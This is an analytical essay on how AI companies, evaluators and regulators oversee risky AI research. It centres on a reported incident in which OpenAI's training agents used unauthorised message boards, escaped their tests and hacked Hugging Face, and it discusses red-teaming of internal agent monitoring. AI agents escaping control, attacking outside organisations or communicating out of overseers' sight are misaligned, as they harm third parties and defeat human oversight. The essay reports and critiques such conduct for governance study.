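| Researchers describe ExploitGym in a paper | Conference ethics review | Only if they submitted the paper, and then only to the paper |
| OpenAI trains the agents | ACM's call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning | Only to staff who belonged to ACM |
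| OpenAI tests the agents | Review of a project before it starts | No, because OpenAI did not need outside approval or money |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | None | No |
| OpenAI reports what happened | USENIX's ethics appendix | Only if OpenAI submitted a paper there |

A reviewer of the ExploitGym paper could have asked for a warning that users should isolate the agents. That would have been useful advice, but a company could ignore it. OpenAI presented its own account at Black Hat, a commercial security conference, rather than at a society's conference. The harm had already happened before a society had anything to review.

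Outsiders learned a lot about the agents because OpenAI gave them access. According to the opening of the investigators' report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three people worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. But OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to 7 to 13 July, and the investigators were not to judge the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage or its plans to prevent another attack. At Black Hat, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

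### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

Companies mostly govern such risks with safety frameworks. In these documents, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a weapon or speeding up AI research, and describes what it will do if a model's capabilities reach a given threshold. A framework is more specific than a society's ethics code, and tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the company usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

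METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much room that leaves. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The finding on capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

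The August report also had public and private versions, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had sped up significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Neither version was false, but the public one would have left readers more reassured than Anthropic itself was.

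Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to gain work from this arrangement, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

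In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

### Who controls the evaluators' reports?

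The arrangements differ in what the evaluators may publish. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic's promise that it cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe tighter limits on publication.

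| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture and similar categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
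| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

All three evaluators can tell the public when redactions have affected their work. OpenAI's protocols also allow a waiting period before publication. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

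Transluce's last restriction is the most serious. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public what it found about that model. It would have had to rely on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

Even without a veto, a company can leave readers with little evidence. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, a broader right than the one in its October announcement. It explained that the redacted details "could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would also want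 to withhold such details, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent when a company can withdraw their access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money seems a smaller problem, since METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the incidents give companies some reason to be careful about whom they let in.

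Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can change a company's procedures. Before the November agreements, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run of its most capable models. The break-in had given it a strong reason to do so anyway, but the evaluators did identify a gap that a conference reviewer would never have seen.

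### Do companies keep their promises?

These arrangements are voluntary, so it matters how well companies have kept earlier commitments. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments first drawn up in 2023, on subjects such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments.

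The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that it ignored. The study is therefore better evidence about what companies write than about what they do, a weakness it shares with most studies of impact statements. It does show that the public often had no way to check whether a company had kept its word.

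The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, uses expert graders for its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2025 edition, they graded seven companies. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The graders had public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI reported in its answers that it gave early versions of its o3 model to METR, Apollo and another laboratory (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A grader can learn from this that testing took place, but not whether OpenAI would have delayed the model if the results had been bad.

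Both studies are from 2025, so they do not cover the promises of employee-like access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's does not. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. That seems a fair judgement of a programme a few weeks old.

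### The withheld cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

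The companies did roughly what coordinated vulnerability disclosure requires. They told a public authority first, kept the details from attackers and gave people a way to protect themselves by switching to newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies moved up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted internal access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards against users who might ask their models to develop similar attacks.

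No conference has withheld a comparable result, and one probably could not, because the authors might already have posted the paper or given talks about it before a reviewer saw it. The companies could keep the secret because they controlled the models, the computers and the staff who knew. In this respect they also did better than the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, which depended on each author choosing to submit a manuscript.

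However, outsiders have much less to go on now than they did in the 1980s. The scheme used then at least provided for an appeal committee, whereas the companies' statement mentions no role for independent scientists. The official warnings were also hard to interpret. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

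Withholding the methods looks right on the available facts, because publication would have helped attackers before most users could switch. But the decision was easy for the companies, which rely on the same cryptography as everyone else and gave up no product by staying silent. It is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if restraint meant cancelling a profitable model.

### Why companies could do better than societies

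NeurIPS has to influence tens of thousands of authors, while only a few companies build frontier AI. A small group can agree on common practices more easily, and its members can check on each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic said that no single team can explore every useful test, according to VentureBeat. Four companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public information.

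Companies also directly control the research. Managers can stop a project before it starts, disconnect a test from the internet or deny a team the computers it needs. Companies have far better evidence than a reviewer, too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' written reasoning, whereas an ethics reviewer usually has only the paper. Employees also have a stronger reason to listen to a manager than authors have to listen to a reviewer they will never meet. The improved impact assessments that Deng and colleagues heard about suggest this.

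But companies do not always use the control they have. OpenAI owned the computers on which its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, yet it did not prevent the attack in July.

### Why they could do worse

Competition is the main reason to expect less of companies. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers and staff to a rival that does not. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for military uses of AI in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, using a small mathematical model that applies just as well to commercial rivals.

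Each organisation in the model chooses a level of restraint, r, between 0 and 1, and the others' average restraint is r̄. Its payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The first term is the advantage it gains by being less restrained while others hold back. The second is the good reputation that restraint brings, and the third is the cost of restraint. An organisation does best when γ − βr̄ − 2κr = 0. If all of them are alike, r and r̄ are equal, so each chooses

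r = γ / (2κ + β)

With the values Sahoo and colleagues chose (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6), this gives 0.15. Everyone ends up showing little restraint, even though each would gain some reputation from showing more.

Sahoo and colleagues also assume that responsibility weakens as it passes through more hands. With six organisations in a chain, only about 13 percent of it remains enforceable. Multiplying this by the restraint of 0.15 implies that even perfect ethics paperwork would prevent about 2 percent of harm. These figures are illustrative and not based on data. The model also assumes that a binding rule would achieve the restraint it demanded, so it cannot show that such a rule would work. Its useful point is that a company becomes more tempted to cut corners as its rivals become more careful.

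Competition can also occasionally encourage safety measures. Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic had promised them, presumably because OpenAI did not want to look less safe than its rival. But a company can gain most of the benefit to its reputation as soon as it makes such a promise, before it has to do the harder work of keeping it.

Companies' secrecy makes the problem worse. A society's failures are at least partly visible, so researchers could learn that half of the authors they traced had ignored an ethics flag. No outsider could do a similar study of a company's abandoned safety plans. Companies also have more money at stake, because canceling a model may lose them much of what they spent on it, while a conference loses very little by rejecting a paper.

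On balance, companies have far more power over risky research than any professional society has had, but weaker reasons to use it when restraint would cost them money. Most reform proposals try to give companies outside reasons to use that power.

### Duties, staff who object and incident reports

One proposal is to place a stronger legal duty on the people or companies who do the work. The licences for software engineers that ACM opposed would have left out most company researchers. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. This licence would apply to the company, so it could cover training and testing. But the agency would need staff who understood the models, and most of those people work for the companies. Smaller developers would also find a licence harder to afford.

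Sahoo and colleagues want to give institutions a legally protected veto over who may use or receive risky research, with clear triggers, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. The veto would not cover inquiry or publication, which addresses much of the concern about academic freedom. The veto would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not yet transferred or released the model that did most of the damage.

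Employees are often the only people who know about a danger at that stage. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish people who raise concerns, and to let staff anonymously contact the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A computing society could be that organisation if it revived the kind of help that IEEE once gave the BART engineers. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law that forbids frontier companies from retaliating against certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers. This protection is valuable, but someone must still be willing to risk their career.

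Incident reports would depend less on individual courage. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for an international body to receive them. According to The Decoder, METR has a related proposal that companies log cases of agents misbehaving and let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

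Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation would prefer a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents without needing an airline's permission. Such a body would fix the investigation's most obvious fault, which was that OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer. Creating it would require a law, because no company has offered outsiders that much freedom.

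### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act already gives a public authority some of these powers. Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU have had legal duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

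These sanctions are far stronger than rejecting a paper, and a company cannot escape them by publishing elsewhere. It could stop selling its models in Europe, but it would lose a very large market.

The dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption protects scientists from having to satisfy a product regulator each time they run an experiment. Some lawyers argue that it also puts tests such as OpenAI's out of the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

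The Act's text also supports a stricter reading. Suppliers of the most capable models must address risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. But the duty applies to models on the European market, and a company might never sell the model that caused the damage. If the exemption covers unsold models, a company could face stricter rules for a chatbot it sells than for a more dangerous system it does not sell.

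The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which gives the companies' lawyers a second point to dispute.
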